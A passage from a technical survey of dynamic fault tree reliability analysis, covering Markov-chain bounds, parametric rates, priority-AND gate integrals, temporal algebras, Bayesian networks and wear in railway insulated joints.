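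The program's lower bound on the mean time to failure always reached at least 95 per cent of the true value very quickly. Tightening the upper bound took 90 to 99 per cent of the computation time.

The size of the optimistic estimates helps to explain this. If 100 components each have a failure rate of 0.001 per hour, the last of them fails after about 5,200 hours on average. Suppose the system's true mean time to failure is only 100 hours, and the unexplored states have a combined probability of 1 per cent. Those states can add about 50 hours to the upper bound. If the system would actually last another 100 hours from those states, treating them as immediate failures would reduce the lower bound by only one hour.

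An engineer who only needs to show that a system lasts long enough can therefore stop early. Getting a value with 10 per cent accuracy may require exploring almost the whole chain, and the method can then be slower than building the chain in the normal way. The program also has to keep track of the partial chain and construct the upper bound, which Katoen and Stoelinga say takes a lot of computation.

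Unreliability has no such problem with huge optimistic estimates, because an unexplored state with a probability of 1 per cent can widen the gap by at most 0.01. But even that is too much if failures are rare. For the largest vehicle design, which has an unreliability of 0.017, a relative error of 1 per cent is 0.00017. For a system with an unreliability of 10⁻⁹, it would be 10⁻¹¹, and the program would have to explore far more improbable sequences of failures.

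Ghadhab and colleagues describe bounds only for unreliability and the mean time to failure. They calculated the measures for degraded cars from the full chain.

### Systems that can survive the failure of every component

The upper bound on the mean time to failure is valid only if the system always fails once all its components have failed, regardless of the order. A priority-AND gate on its own violates this assumption. If both its inputs have a failure rate of 0.001 per hour, the optimistic chain gives an upper bound of 1,500 hours, but the true mean is infinite because the gate may never fail.

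A tree can contain such a gate and still satisfy the assumption. In the three-component tree with A, B and C, the priority-AND gate may become fail-safe, but the spare gate causes the system to fail once B and C have both failed.

According to Katoen and Stoelinga, a program can check the assumption automatically before it builds any states. It uses whole numbers to represent the order of failures and translates the tree into constraints on the differences between them. A constraint solver can then search for an order in which every component fails but the top event doesn't occur. If there is none, the upper bound is safe.

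For trees that fail this check, Volk and colleagues suggest a conditional measure, the mean time to failure given that the system eventually fails. For the priority-AND gate above, this is 1,500 hours. It should appear with the probability of ever failing, here 0.5, because it excludes the systems that survive. The bounds on unreliability don't need the assumption, because their optimistic chain allows the system to survive forever.

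### Cutting off improbable states

Another approach is to leave out states that hardly affect the result. Yevkin (2016) suggests an approximation that cuts off, combines and eliminates states while converting the tree to a Markov chain. The approximation is valid when probabilities are small. If components can be repaired, the mean time to repair must also be much shorter than the mean time to failure.

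Conditions like these make an approximation plausible, but they alone do not guarantee a bound. In the example with two pairs, suppose an analyst explores the states with up to one failure and discards the state in which each pair has lost a unit. The calculated unreliability at 100 hours is then 0.0159 instead of 0.0180, which understates the risk by 12 per cent. To guarantee an upper bound, the analyst must add the probability of entering the discarded state, 0.0318, which gives 0.0477. Ghadhab and colleagues use truncation with this correction for unreliability.

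Lazy verification, a later extension of partial exploration, also gives guaranteed bounds and can handle repairs. Counting unexplored states as failed still gives an upper bound on the unreliability, and counting them as permanently working gives a lower bound, even though repairs add loops to the chain. The optimistic chain no longer gives a valid upper bound on the mean time to failure, because repairs can keep a system running long after each of its components has failed at least once.

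Repairs also matter if the question is whether the system is down at a particular moment. An unexplored state in which the system has failed cannot count towards the lower bound, because a repair may have restored the system by that moment.

These guarantees also depend on the numerical solver. Some iterative solvers can stop before reaching the correct value, so even a correctly constructed chain may produce a false bound. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* describes options that prevent this or use exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

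## The motorcycle with one spare wheel: leaving failure rates unknown

All the calculations so far need a number for every failure rate. Early in a design, these numbers are often unavailable because nobody has chosen the components, and later an engineer may know them only roughly. Volk and colleagues therefore let the analyst leave some rates as symbols and ask which values would make the system reliable enough.

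One of Volk and colleagues' examples is a motorcycle with two wheels and a spare that fits either. The motorcycle fails when a wheel fails and no working spare is available. One wheel has failure rate x, and the spare has rate y. The other wheel has rate 1, so time is measured in units of its mean lifetime. Volk and colleagues use a warm spare, but a cold one gives shorter formulas.

### A formula instead of a number

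The first wheel fails after a time of 1/(x + 1) on average. With probability x/(x + 1) it is the wheel with rate x. The motorcycle then runs on wheels with rates 1 and y, and the next failure stops it after another 1/(1 + y) on average. Otherwise the wheel with rate 1 fails first, which leaves rates x and y and a further 1/(x + y). So the mean time to failure is

MTTF = 1/(x + 1) + x/((x + 1)(1 + y)) + 1/((x + 1)(x + y)).

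If x and y are both 1, this is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Without the spare it would be 1/2.

Differentiating the formula shows which component is more worth improving. At x = y = 1, the derivative is −3/8 with respect to x and −1/4 with respect to y, so a 10 per cent reduction should add about 0.038 to the mean time to failure if made to x and about 0.025 if made to y. The exact gains are 0.040 and 0.026, so a better wheel helps more than a better spare.

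Derivatives are reliable only for small changes. If x falls from 1 to 0.1, the derivative predicts a mean time to failure of 1.34, but the formula gives 1.78.

### Parametric chains and state elimination

A parametric Markov chain has rates or probabilities that are polynomials in unknown parameters. Two components can share a parameter, for example with rates λ and 2λ. Volk and colleagues found that Storm's state generation works almost unchanged with symbolic rates, because the chain's structure doesn't depend on the rates' values as long as none is zero.

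A program can use state elimination to get a formula from a larger chain. The method's two operations are bypassing a state and removing a loop from a state to itself (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022, *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*).

In the motorcycle's chain, the state in which the wheel with rate x has failed leads only to system failure. The program replaces this state with a direct transition from the start to system failure, with probability x/(x + 1). To keep the mean time correct, it adds the expected time in the removed state, x/(x + 1) × 1/(1 + y), to the time spent at the start. After it does the same for the other intermediate state, the total time at the start equals the formula above.

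Loops appear once the model includes repairs. Suppose all three wheels have rate 1 and a workshop replaces the failed wheel at rate r. From the damaged state, the motorcycle fails with probability 2/(2 + r) and returns to the start with probability r/(2 + r). Bypassing the damaged state therefore gives the start state a loop with probability r/(2 + r). Each round takes 1/2 + 1/(2 + r) on average. To remove the loop, we divide this time by the probability that the round ends in failure, 2/(2 + r). The mean time to failure is then 1 + r/4, so a repair rate of 4 doubles it compared with no repairs.

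State elimination uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so if the rates are polynomials, the result is a ratio of polynomials. This also holds for the probability that the system ever fails. For example, that probability is α/(α + β) for a priority-AND gate whose left input fails at rate α and whose right input fails at rate β.

Unreliability at a fixed time involves exponentials. A single wheel has failed by time t with probability 1 − e^(−xt), which can't be written as a ratio of polynomials in x. The motorcycle's unreliability contains three exponentials, with exponents −(x + 1)t, −(1 + y)t and −(x + y)t. *Transient analysis of acyclic markov chains* (Maire, Reibman and Trivedi, 1987) describes how a program can derive formulas in t for chains without loops. But solvers for polynomial inequalities can't process the exponentials, so the 2016 method covers the mean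 time to failure and the probability of ever failing but not unreliability at a given time.

### Dividing the rates into regions

Suppose the motorcycle needs a mean time to failure of at least 1.5. Volk and colleagues use PROPhESY, a program for parametric Markov models, to divide the possible values of x and y into rectangles. For each rectangle, a solver looks for a pair of rates that misses the target and a pair that meets it. If no pair misses the target, the whole rectangle meets it. If no pair meets the target, the whole rectangle misses it. If both kinds of pair exist, the program splits the rectangle.

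With a cold spare one can do this by hand, because the mean time to failure falls whenever x or y rises. The lowest value in a rectangle is then at the corner with the highest rates, and the highest value is at the opposite corner. If x and y can each be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the mean time to failure ranges from 1.07 to 5.54, so the square is undecided. Splitting it into quarters gives:

| x | y | Lowest MTTF | Highest MTTF | Target of 1.5 |
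| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.56 | 5.54 | met |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.22 | 2.08 | undecided |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.32 | 2.48 | undecided |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.56 | undecided |

If the program splits the last quarter again at 0.7, three of its four parts miss the target everywhere. Only the part next to the first quarter is still undecided.

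The border between good and bad rates is a curve, so some rectangles along it always remain undecided. The program stops when it has decided a chosen share of the area, such as 95 per cent. Jansen and colleagues recommend first computing the result at some sample points to find rectangles that are likely to lie entirely on one side of the border, so that fewer attempts fail.

### When the extremes are not the worst cases

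Checking corners fails if the mean time to failure isn't monotonic, meaning that it falls and then rises again as a rate increases. Volk and colleagues plot an example with components of rates 1, 100 and x. The following tree with the same three rates also has this property. Component C has rate 1 and brings the system down on its own. The system also fails if B, with rate 100, fails before D, with rate x. The mean time to failure is

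((1 + x)² + 100) / ((1 + x)(101 + x)).

| Failure rate of D | MTTF |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.51 |

If D hardly ever fails, the system lasts until C fails. The same is true if D fails very quickly, because it then usually fails before B, which makes the priority-AND gate fail-safe. The worst failure rate for D lies in between, at about 10.

If the mean time to failure must be at least 0.4, the system misses the target for all rates x between about 1.6 and 63. An analyst who checks only x = 0 and x = 100 would conclude that every rate in between is acceptable. A solver that examines the formula over the whole interval finds the unacceptable rates.

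### Where the formulas become too large

In 2016 the method worked for trees with up to three unknown rates and about 20 basic events. For the standard version of NASA's example computer, Volk and colleagues needed five seconds to compute a formula with more than 400 terms in its numerator, compared with six for the motorcycle. Deciding 90 per cent of the parameter space took less than four minutes. They left larger trees as an open problem because the parameters appear throughout the chain.

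The number of parameters is a bigger obstacle than the number of states. Jansen and colleagues give a family of chains with n parameters and only n + 2 states, in which the probability of reaching the target is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). This product has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out, more than a million for 20 parameters. By contrast, the formula for a variant of an electronic circuit model with around 300,000 states had 4,640 terms, and a program found it in about 90 seconds.

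Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) avoid the formula in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* by using a method called parameter lifting. It gives each state its own copy of every parameter and considers only the lowest and highest values of each copy. This turns the parametric chain into an ordinary model with a choice in each state, and standard algorithms find the combinations of choices with the lowest and highest probabilities.

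In their example, a coin shows heads with an unknown probability x between 0.3 and 0.6. The chance of heads followed by tails is x(1 − x), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25. Parameter lifting lets x take a different value on each toss. Its upper bound uses 0.6 and then 0.3, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and its lower bound uses 0.3 and then 0.6, which gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. These bounds are safe but wide because a real coin has the same bias on both tosses. Splitting the range at 0.45 narrows the overall bounds to 0.165 and 0.33. Checking only x = 0.3 and x = 0.6 in the original formula would give at most 0.24 and miss the true maximum of 0.25 at x = 0.5.

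For the motorcycle, the bounds on the mean time to failure are exact, because in every state the lowest rates give the longest life and the highest rates the shortest. The method of Quatmann and colleagues requires transition probabilities to be polynomials, and x/(x + 1) isn't one, so the chain must first be uniformised with a fixed clock rate q, which replaces x/(x + 1) with x/q.

Parameter lifting can handle models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions, but Jansen and colleagues put its practical limit at about 15 parameters if the copies conflict strongly, because the number of rectangles grows exponentially. It can also stall with a single parameter. On a protocol for distributed computers, it decided 64 per cent of the parameter space within milliseconds but only 2 per cent more in the rest of the hour. Solvers for polynomial inequalities decided 99 per cent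 in 15 seconds.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) drops several of the method's restrictions and tightens the bounds by transforming the chain to reduce conflicts between copies. For instance, there would be no conflict if a program could treat the two coin tosses as one step with probability x(1 − x).

### Unreliability with unknown rates

Volk and colleagues left unreliability at a fixed time to future work and suggested adapting a method for biochemical networks. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) instead divides the mission into short steps of length δ, allows at most one timed transition per step, and applies parameter lifting to the resulting discrete model. This method also covers models with unresolved choices.

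Ignoring second transitions within a step makes the calculated unreliability too low, by at most

1 − e^(−λt) (1 + λδ)^(t/δ),

where λ is the highest exit rate. If none of the motorcycle's rates exceeds 1, λ is at most 2. For a mission of length 0.1 in 100 steps, the error is at most 0.0002, compared with an unreliability of 0.0175 when all three rates are 1. Ten times as many steps reduce the error bound to a tenth. Two other approximations add errors of their own, but the user can make the total as small as necessary. In experiments with an implementation in Storm, the conversion to discrete steps was the main bottleneck.

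### Derivatives and random samples

An engineer who has a reasonable estimate for every rate may only need to know which estimates matter most. Derivatives of the unreliability or the mean time to failure show this, and Ou and Dugan applied sensitivity analysis to modular dynamic fault trees in 2000. But without a formula, each uncertain rate adds as many equations as the chain itself has. In *Approximate sensitivity analysis for acyclic Markov reliability models*, Dugan and Ou (2003) propose an approximation for chains without loops that requires less computation, and they report that it performed quite well in test cases.

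Another option is to draw the uncertain rates at random many times and solve the chain for each draw. Haverkort and Meeuwissen (1995), in *Sensitivity & Uncertainty Analysis of Markov-Reward Models*, compared this with the usual derivative method on a repairable system of one unit and one standby unit, whose failure rates could vary by a factor of a thousand. The derivative method estimated the average long-run performance at 0.9856. Sampling gave 0.9848 if the two failure rates were independent and 0.9839 if they rose and fell together, as they might if the same expert had guessed both. The shortfall from perfect performance was up to 12 per cent larger than the derivative method estimated.

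Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates*, derive a statistical guarantee from such samples. Each sample gives a curve of unreliability over time, and their program computes a band around roughly 100 of these curves. It then calculates a lower bound on the probability that a new sample's curve lies inside the band. In an epidemic model, this bound was 79.4 per cent for a wide band and 7.5 per cent for a narrow one, with 99 per cent confidence.

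Sampling can handle far more unknown rates than the 2016 formulas could. Solving 100 samples took 28 seconds for a level crossing with 29 unknown rates and 194 seconds for a version of the example computer with 24. Both times are for partial chains whose bounds were within 1 per cent of each other. Computing the bands took about half a minute more.

The guarantee depends on the distribution from which the analyst draws the rates. In the tree with components B, C and D, if every failure rate of D from 0 to 100 is equally likely, about 61 per cent of samples miss the target of 0.4. If the analyst believes that D's rate is between 70 and 100, no sample misses the target, but the system could still miss it if D turned out to be more reliable than expected.

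## A two-component priority gate: solving without a Markov chain

Most of the calculations so far used a Markov chain. For a priority-AND gate with two inputs, a single integral gives the failure probability directly. The integral also works for components that wear out, which a Markov chain can only approximate, by building their failure times from several exponential stages.

### The integral

The gate has A on the left and B on the right, and the two components fail independently. Write F_A(t) for the probability that A has failed by time t, and f_B for the probability density of B's failure time. B fails in a short interval dy around time y with probability f_B(y) dy. The gate fails at that moment if A has already failed, which has probability F_A(y). Adding up all the possible moments gives the probability that A fails before B and both fail by time t:

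P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f_B(y) F_A(y) dy.

If A and B have constant failure rates a and b, the integrand is b e^(−by) (1 − e^(−ay)). Integrating its two parts separately gives

P(t) = 1 − e^(−bt) − (b/(a + b)) (1 − e^(−(a+b)t)).

With both rates at 0.001 per hour, this is 0.09516 − 0.5 × 0.18127 = 0.00453 at 100 hours. As t grows, the exponentials approach zero and P(t) approaches a/(a + b), the probability that the gate ever fails.

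The probabilities of the two orders must add up to the failure probability of an AND gate, which provides a simple check. If the components have failure rates of 0.001 and 0.003 per hour, the priority gate fails by 100 hours with probability 0.0119 when the more reliable component is on the left and 0.0127 when it is on the right. Before rounding, these add up to 0.0247, the product of the probabilities that each component has failed (0.0952 and 0.2592). If A and B have the same distribution, both orders are equally likely and P(t) = F(t)²/2, whatever that distribution is.

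The formula can be inaccurate for very reliable components. With both rates at 10⁻⁹ per hour and a ten-hour mission, the true probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the formula computes it as the difference between two terms of about 10⁻⁸. Ordinary computer arithmetic can introduce an error of around 10⁻¹⁶ in 1 − e^(−bt), which is larger than the probability itself. The approximation abt²/2 is much more accurate here.

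Spare gates have similar formulas. A cold spare starts its life when the primary fails, so the gate's failure time is the sum of two lifetimes, and its density is ∫₀ᶻ f_X(x) f_Y(z − x) dx for a primary X and a spare Y. For a warm spare with the same active rate λ as the primary and dormancy factor d, Wei and Fang (2022), in *Safety Analysis Method of Mixed Failure Model using Temporal Bayesian Network*, derive the unreliability

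((1 + d)/d) (1 − e^(−λt)) − (1/d) (1 − e^(−(1+d)λt)).

With λ = 0.001 and d = 0.5, this gives the 0.0069 at 100 hours that the first section listed for warm standby.

For spares that wear out, the modeller must also choose what a dormancy factor of 0.5 means. Suppose a unit in use survives t hours with probability e^(−(t/1,000)²), and a spare of this type waits for 1,000 hours. Ruijters and Stoelinga let a dormant spare age at half speed, so it ends the wait as worn as a unit that has run for 500 hours and survives with probability 0.78. Wei and Fang instead halve the failure rate a running unit would have at each moment, which gives 0.61. With exponential lifetimes, the two definitions agree.

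### Using one gate's result in the next

The integral gives a complete failure-time distribution, which can be an input to another gate. Ruijters and Stoelinga credit Amari and colleagues with an exact method that works through a whole tree in this way without using states.

The cascaded priority-AND system shows how much this can save. Its twelve components form three groups of four, A, C and D, and the system fails if D is the last group to fail. Each group has failed by time t with probability (1 − e^(−t))⁴, so

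P(1) = ∫₀¹ f_D(y) F_A(y) F_C(y) dy = (1 − e⁻¹)¹²/3 = 0.001357.

Galileo needed 4,113 states to compute this value. Unlike the small chains for this system, the integral doesn't require identical components. With twelve different failure rates, only the functions inside the integral would change.

Putting a cold standby pair's actual distribution into the integral also gives the exact value, avoiding the error that arose in modular solution when a single exponential component replaced the pair below a priority-AND gate. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention a method by Liu and colleagues that similarly collapses static subtrees below a dynamic gate but keeps more information about their distributions.

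A priority-AND gate with many inputs is no harder. For inputs 1 to n in that order, start with G₁ = F₁ and calculate

G_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f_k(y) G_(k−1)(y) dy

for each further input. G_n is the gate's failure probability. With exponential components it is a sum of at most n + 1 terms.

All this requires the inputs of each gate to be independent, and a shared component breaks that condition. In the three-component tree from the second section, B is an input both of the priority-AND gate with A and of the spare gate with C. One can still calculate the top event by adding the probabilities of the two gates and subtracting the probability that both have failed. With the earlier rates, the priority-AND gate has failed by 100 hours with probability 0.004528 and the spare gate with probability 0.006904. The overlap, in which A fails before B and C fails as well, needs an integral of its own and comes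 to 0.000294. The result is

0.004528 + 0.006904 − 0.000294 = 0.011138,

as the eight-state Markov chain gave.

### An algebra of failure times

In a larger tree, finding the overlaps by inspection is hopeless. Merle, Roussel, Lesage and Bobbio therefore developed an algebra that simplifies the tree before anyone integrates, in *Probabilistic Algebraic Analysis of Fault Trees With Priority Dynamic Gates* (2010). In ordinary Boolean algebra, an event is either true or false. In theirs, it has a failure time, which is infinite if the event never happens. There are three temporal operators besides AND and OR:

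| Expression | Failure time |
| --- | --- |
| A + B (OR) | the earlier of the two times |
| A · B (AND) | the later of the two times |
| A ⊲ B (before) | A's time if A fails before B, otherwise infinity |
| A △ B (simultaneous) | the common time if A and B fail together, otherwise infinity |
| A ⊴ B (inclusive before) | A's time if A fails before B or together with it, otherwise infinity |

Two constants complete the algebra. Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues define ALWAYS as having failure time zero and NEVER as having failure time infinity in *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving*.

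A priority-AND gate is written as B · (A ⊴ B). If A fails first, the expression equals B's failure time, which is the later of the two. Otherwise, it equals infinity. Elderhalli and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify that this expression agrees with their formal definition of the gate.

Replacing every gate by its expression gives the structure function, a formula for the top event in terms of the basic events. One can then simplify it with rules that follow from the definitions. For example, (A ⊲ B) · (B ⊲ A) is NEVER, because one of the two brackets is always infinite. And (A + B) ⊲ C equals (A ⊲ C) + (B ⊲ C), since the earlier of A and B precedes C exactly when at least one of them does. For the cascaded system, ignoring ties, the two nested priority-AND gates reduce to

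D · (A ⊲ D) · (C ⊲ D),

which is the condition that D fails last and leads straight to the integral above.

The goal is an OR of several products, each describing a set of failure orders that bring the system down. Merle and his co-authors prove that any arrangement of priority gates has such a form, even if basic events occur more than once. The form describes how the system can fail but contains no failure rates, so the analyst can choose the distributions later.

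The 2010 algebra covers only static gates, priority-AND gates and functional dependencies, where the failure times of the inputs completely determine the output. In a spare gate, the failure of the primary also changes how fast the spare fails. *Analytical Calculation of Failure Probabilities in Dynamic Fault Trees including Spare Gates* adds an expression for spare gates that works for any distribution, and *Quantitative Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees based on the Structure Function* extends the probability calculation to any dynamic fault tree. Repairs remain a problem because each event has a single failure time, so it cannot fail, recover and fail again.

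### Cut sequences and the return of the cost

A cut sequence is an ordered cut set, a sequence of component failures that brings the system down. In 2004, Tang and Dugan proposed a simple method for finding cut sequences. It replaces the dynamic gates with static ones, finds the minimal cut sets, and then adds the order requirements.

Ruijters and Stoelinga apply this to the first section's system with a switch S, a primary unit P and a backup B. Its cut sequences are ⟨S, P⟩, ⟨P, B⟩ and ⟨B, P⟩. Order matters only for S and P, so they can also write the failure condition as "P and B" or "P, with S before P". With the earlier numbers, these two terms have probabilities 0.01 and 0.005, and subtracting the overlap gives 0.0145, as before.

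This correction for overlaps is called inclusion–exclusion. With m terms, it involves up to 2ᵐ − 1 combinations, so three terms need at most seven probabilities, but twenty may need more than a million. Each combination that involves an order also needs an integral. Ruijters and Stoelinga consider the approach impractical for larger trees because of these repeated integrations. Zhou, Xiang and Wong (2020) also attribute the long computation times of algebraic methods to inclusion–exclusion, and they use conditional binary decision diagrams for trees with spare gates. Another algebra, by Long and colleagues, led to multiple integrals so difficult that they presented only the case in which all failure and repair rates are identical.

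Choosing terms that don't overlap avoids the subtraction. For the switch system, "P and B" and "P, with S before P, and B still working" have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, which can be added directly. Schilling (2015), in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation*, does this with a temporal logic he developed while working on functional safety at BMW. He found there that static trees gave overly conservative results for modern electronics. His rules first reduce the tree to minimal cut sequences and then make them mutually exclusive. He also provides two approximations to shorten the calculation.

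Complete failure orders never overlap, but a cut set with n components can have up to n! of them. That is 3,628,800 for ten components and 479,001,600 for the twelve in the cascaded system. A third of those 479,001,600 orders cause the system to fail, and a single integral covers them all because the outcome depends only on which group fails last. Many priority-AND gates over the same components, or gates that share spares, can remove this advantage, as they do for a Markov chain.

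To store the sequences more compactly, Rauzy modified a type of binary decision diagram to record order as well as membership, and used it to find minimal cut sequences. The diagram saves space by sharing endings. In the switch system, ⟨S, P⟩ and ⟨B, P⟩ both end with P, so they can share the same final part. A diagram of all the orders of ten components needs only one part for each set of components that have yet to fail, 1,024 in total, instead of 3.6 million sequences. But 1,024 is also the number of states in a Markov chain that tracks which of the ten have failed. Like the chain, the diagram avoids n! growth by merging histories with the same future, but it still grows exponentially.

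Simulation also avoids the integrals. In *Quantitative Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees*, Merle, Roussel and colleagues use the structure function and its minimal cut sequences as input to a Monte Carlo simulation and report good agreement with theoretical results.

### Dividing time into slices

*A discrete-time Bayesian network reliability modeling and analysis framework* (Boudali and Dugan, 2005) replaces the integrals with sums. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows represent direct influences. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows leading to it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

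A static fault tree converts easily into such a network, as Portinale describes in *Bayesian Belief Networks in Reliability*. Each event becomes a variable with two values, failed and working, and each gate's table contains only zeros and ones. To capture the order of failures as well, Boudali and Dugan divide the mission into n time slices. Each component's variable has one value for each slice in which the component could fail and one for surviving the mission. The table for a priority-AND gate compares the slices in which its inputs fail.

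Analysts can also use networks to diagnose failures. If the switch system has failed by the end of the mission, the probability that the backup has failed is 0.01/0.0145, or 69 per cent, and the probability that the switch has failed is 0.0055/0.0145, or 38 per cent. A maintenance engineer would therefore inspect the backup first. Portinale adds that networks can handle uncertain failure rates and components with more than two states.

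The disadvantage is the size of the tables. A gate with k inputs and n time slices needs (n + 1)^(k+1) entries. That is 9,261 entries for two inputs and 20 slices, about 4 million for four inputs and 20 slices, and over 10 billion for four inputs and 100 slices.

### How large the error is

If A and B fail in the same slice, the network doesn't record which failed first. The program therefore needs a rule for ties, and a simple one is to count either all of them or none of them as gate failures.

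For two components with the same continuous distribution, one can calculate the resulting error exactly. Let p be the probability that a component fails during the mission and p_i the probability that it fails in slice i, so that the p_i add up to p. The exact answer is p²/2. Both components fail in the same slice with probability Σp_i², and in different slices with probability p² − Σp_i². In half of the latter cases A comes first. The network therefore gives

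(p² + Σp_i²)/2 if ties count as failures of the gate, and (p² − Σp_i²)/2 if they don't.

Either way the answer is off by Σp_i²/2, which is a fraction Σp_i²/p² of the exact value. For a fixed total p, Σp_i² is smallest when all n of the p_i equal p/n, which makes it p²/n, so the relative error is at least 1/n.

For the gate with two rates of 0.001 per hour, whose exact failure probability at 100 hours is 0.004528, equal slices give these results:

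| Slices | Ties fail the gate | Ties are harmless | Relative error | Entries in the gate's table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.009056 | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.004981 | 0.004075 | 10% | 1,331 |
| 20 | 0.004755 | 0.004301 | 5% | 9,261 |
| 100 | 0.004573 | 0.004483 | 1% | 1,030,301 |
| 1,000 | 0.004533 | 0.004523 | 0.1% | 1,003,003,001 |

With a single slice, the gate is either an AND gate or a gate that never fails. Each additional correct digit then requires a table about a thousand times larger.

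Counting half of each tie as a gate failure would remove the error in this example, but a small error remains if the components have different failure rates. With a rate of 0.003 for A and 0.001 for B, a single slice would give 0.0123 instead of 0.0127. Doubling the number of slices cuts the error to roughly a quarter.

Wei and Fang measured the error of a discrete-time network on a complete system, the X2000 spacecraft avionics. Every component had a failure rate of 0.05 per hour, the mission lasted 100 hours, and the network had 20 slices. Compared with the exact Markov solution, the network's estimate of the system's failure probability was off by at most 0.0154 and by 0.0032 on average.

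These errors are small partly because the X2000 tree contains no priority-AND gate. Its only dynamic gate is a warm spare for a data bus. The rest are AND and OR gates, which cause no error at the end of a slice because the slices in which the inputs fail determine exactly the slice in which the output fails. A priority-AND gate with the same failure rates, mission and number of slices would have an error of 0.062, or 12.6 per cent of the exact value, at the end of the mission if all ties counted one way. The error exceeds the minimum of 5 per cent because most failures happen in the early slices.

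### Smaller tables and better slices

Several researchers have tried to shrink the tables. According to Wei and Fang, Khakzad and colleagues split a large table among intermediate nodes, and Fang and colleagues stored it as a decision tree. *Discrete-Time Bayesian Networks Applied to Flexible Coping Strategies* (2023) uses an algorithm to simplify the tables in a model of backup equipment for nuclear plants. The method is still in use, and *Reliability analysis of phased-mission system with common cause failure* (2025) applies it to missions with several phases.

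Marquez, Neil and Fenton, in *A new Bayesian Network approach to Reliability modelling*, object that fixed slices require the analyst to know in advance when failures are likely. Their program starts with a few intervals, computes all the distributions, splits the intervals with the largest estimated error, and repeats until the results settle. They demonstrate it on the processor unit of the cardiac assist system, with fictitious data and components that wear out. After 25 rounds, the program estimated a 0.594 probability that the unit survives a million hours.

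Uneven slices alone can't get below the limit of 1/n, since the proof doesn't assume slices of equal length. At best they make a failure equally likely in every slice, which would reduce the 12.6 per cent in the example to 5 per cent. Marquez and colleagues also spread failure times evenly within each interval instead of treating all ties alike, so the limit doesn't apply directly to their program.

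### Continuous time and two slices

Boudali and Dugan (2006), in *A continuous-time Bayesian network reliability modeling, and analysis framework*, don't divide time into slices. Each variable is the exact failure time, and a formula replaces each table. Integrating over the failure times of a gate's inputs gives the distribution of the gate's own failure time. For the priority-AND gate, integrating over A's failure time gives F_A(y), and integrating over B's then gives the integral at the start of this section. The network organises the integrals but doesn't make them easier to solve, and in a large tree they may have no closed form.

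Wei and Fang solve this problem by dividing the mission into a few pieces and approximating each density by a polynomial on every piece. Sums, products and integrals of polynomials are also polynomials, so the program can calculate them exactly. With three pieces and polynomials of degree five, the largest error for the X2000 system was 0.0021 and the average 0.00023, about a seventh and a fourteenth of the discrete network's errors with 20 slices. The calculation took 12.62 milliseconds. They print the discrete network's time as "79.82m", presumably also milliseconds. Neither time includes preparing the distributions. They tested the discrete network with only one number of slices on one system, so it is unclear how many slices it would need to match this accuracy.

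Dynamic Bayesian networks keep the slices but avoid the large tables. They record whether a component has failed by the end of each step, rather than when it fails, and the tables link only one step to the next. Under the rule Ruijters and Stoelinga give, a priority-AND gate has failed if it had already failed a step earlier, or if both inputs have failed and the right-hand one was still working a step earlier. For A and B, the gate's state depends on four yes-or-no facts, so its table has 16 cases however many steps the mission has.

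With 100 steps this rule gives 0.004573, the same as the discrete-time network when ties count as gate failures. But a tenfold increase in accuracy now takes ten times as many steps instead of a table a thousand times larger. Portinale describes how to convert each dynamic gate into a small network and join these networks at the nodes they share.

The calculation can still grow large even though the tables stay small. To compute the next step exactly, a program may need the joint probabilities of all the variables that affect it. For n components that can only be working or failed, there are up to 2ⁿ of these probabilities, as many as there are sets of failures in a Markov chain. An approximate algorithm by Boyen and Koller, which Portinale also describes, divides the variables into groups and keeps joint probabilities only within each group. This makes the calculation faster but ignores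 some of the dependencies between groups.

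## The railway joint: components that wear out

An electrically insulated railway joint joins two lengths of rail while keeping them electrically separate. Railways use these joints to divide the track into sections and detect trains. Equipment at one end of a section applies a small voltage across the two rails, and a detector at the other end picks it up. A train's axles short-circuit the rails, so the detector no longer picks up the voltage and the signalling system treats the section as occupied. A joint that loses its insulation disrupts traffic. Mechanical breaks are less common but can derail a train.

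In *Reliability-centered Maintenance of the Electrically Insulated Railway Joint via Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters, Guck and colleagues modelled how these joints fail and how maintenance affects them. They worked with ProRail, which manages the Dutch railway network. ProRail and STW funded the research, according to the University of Twente's *ArRangeer* project page.

The joint's fault tree has OR gates, because any one of the failure modes stops the joint from working. It also has rate dependencies, which make some parts wear faster after another has failed. Poor track geometry, for instance, speeds up almost all the other kinds of mechanical damage until someone corrects it. Inspections take place at fixed intervals and lead to a repair if wear has passed a threshold. Some repairs undo only one kind of wear, but a replacement resets every kind.

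### Why a constant failure rate doesn't describe wear

One failure mode is an overhang that bypasses the insulation, which takes five years on average to develop without maintenance. Ruijters and colleagues assume four stages of wear, each lasting 1.25 years on average. A new joint then has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing this way in its first year, and one that has survived four years has a 28 per cent chance of doing so in its fifth. With a constant rate of 0.2 per year, the chance would be 18 per cent in any year, however old the joint was.

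A constant failure rate also makes preventive maintenance useless, because a working joint has no wear to repair. Suppose instead that a joint wears out in four stages, and that inspectors come every three months and restore any joint that has completed at least two. A joint then fails only if it completes three or four stages between two visits. This happens about 0.0023 times a year, or once in 435 years, compared with once in five years without inspections.

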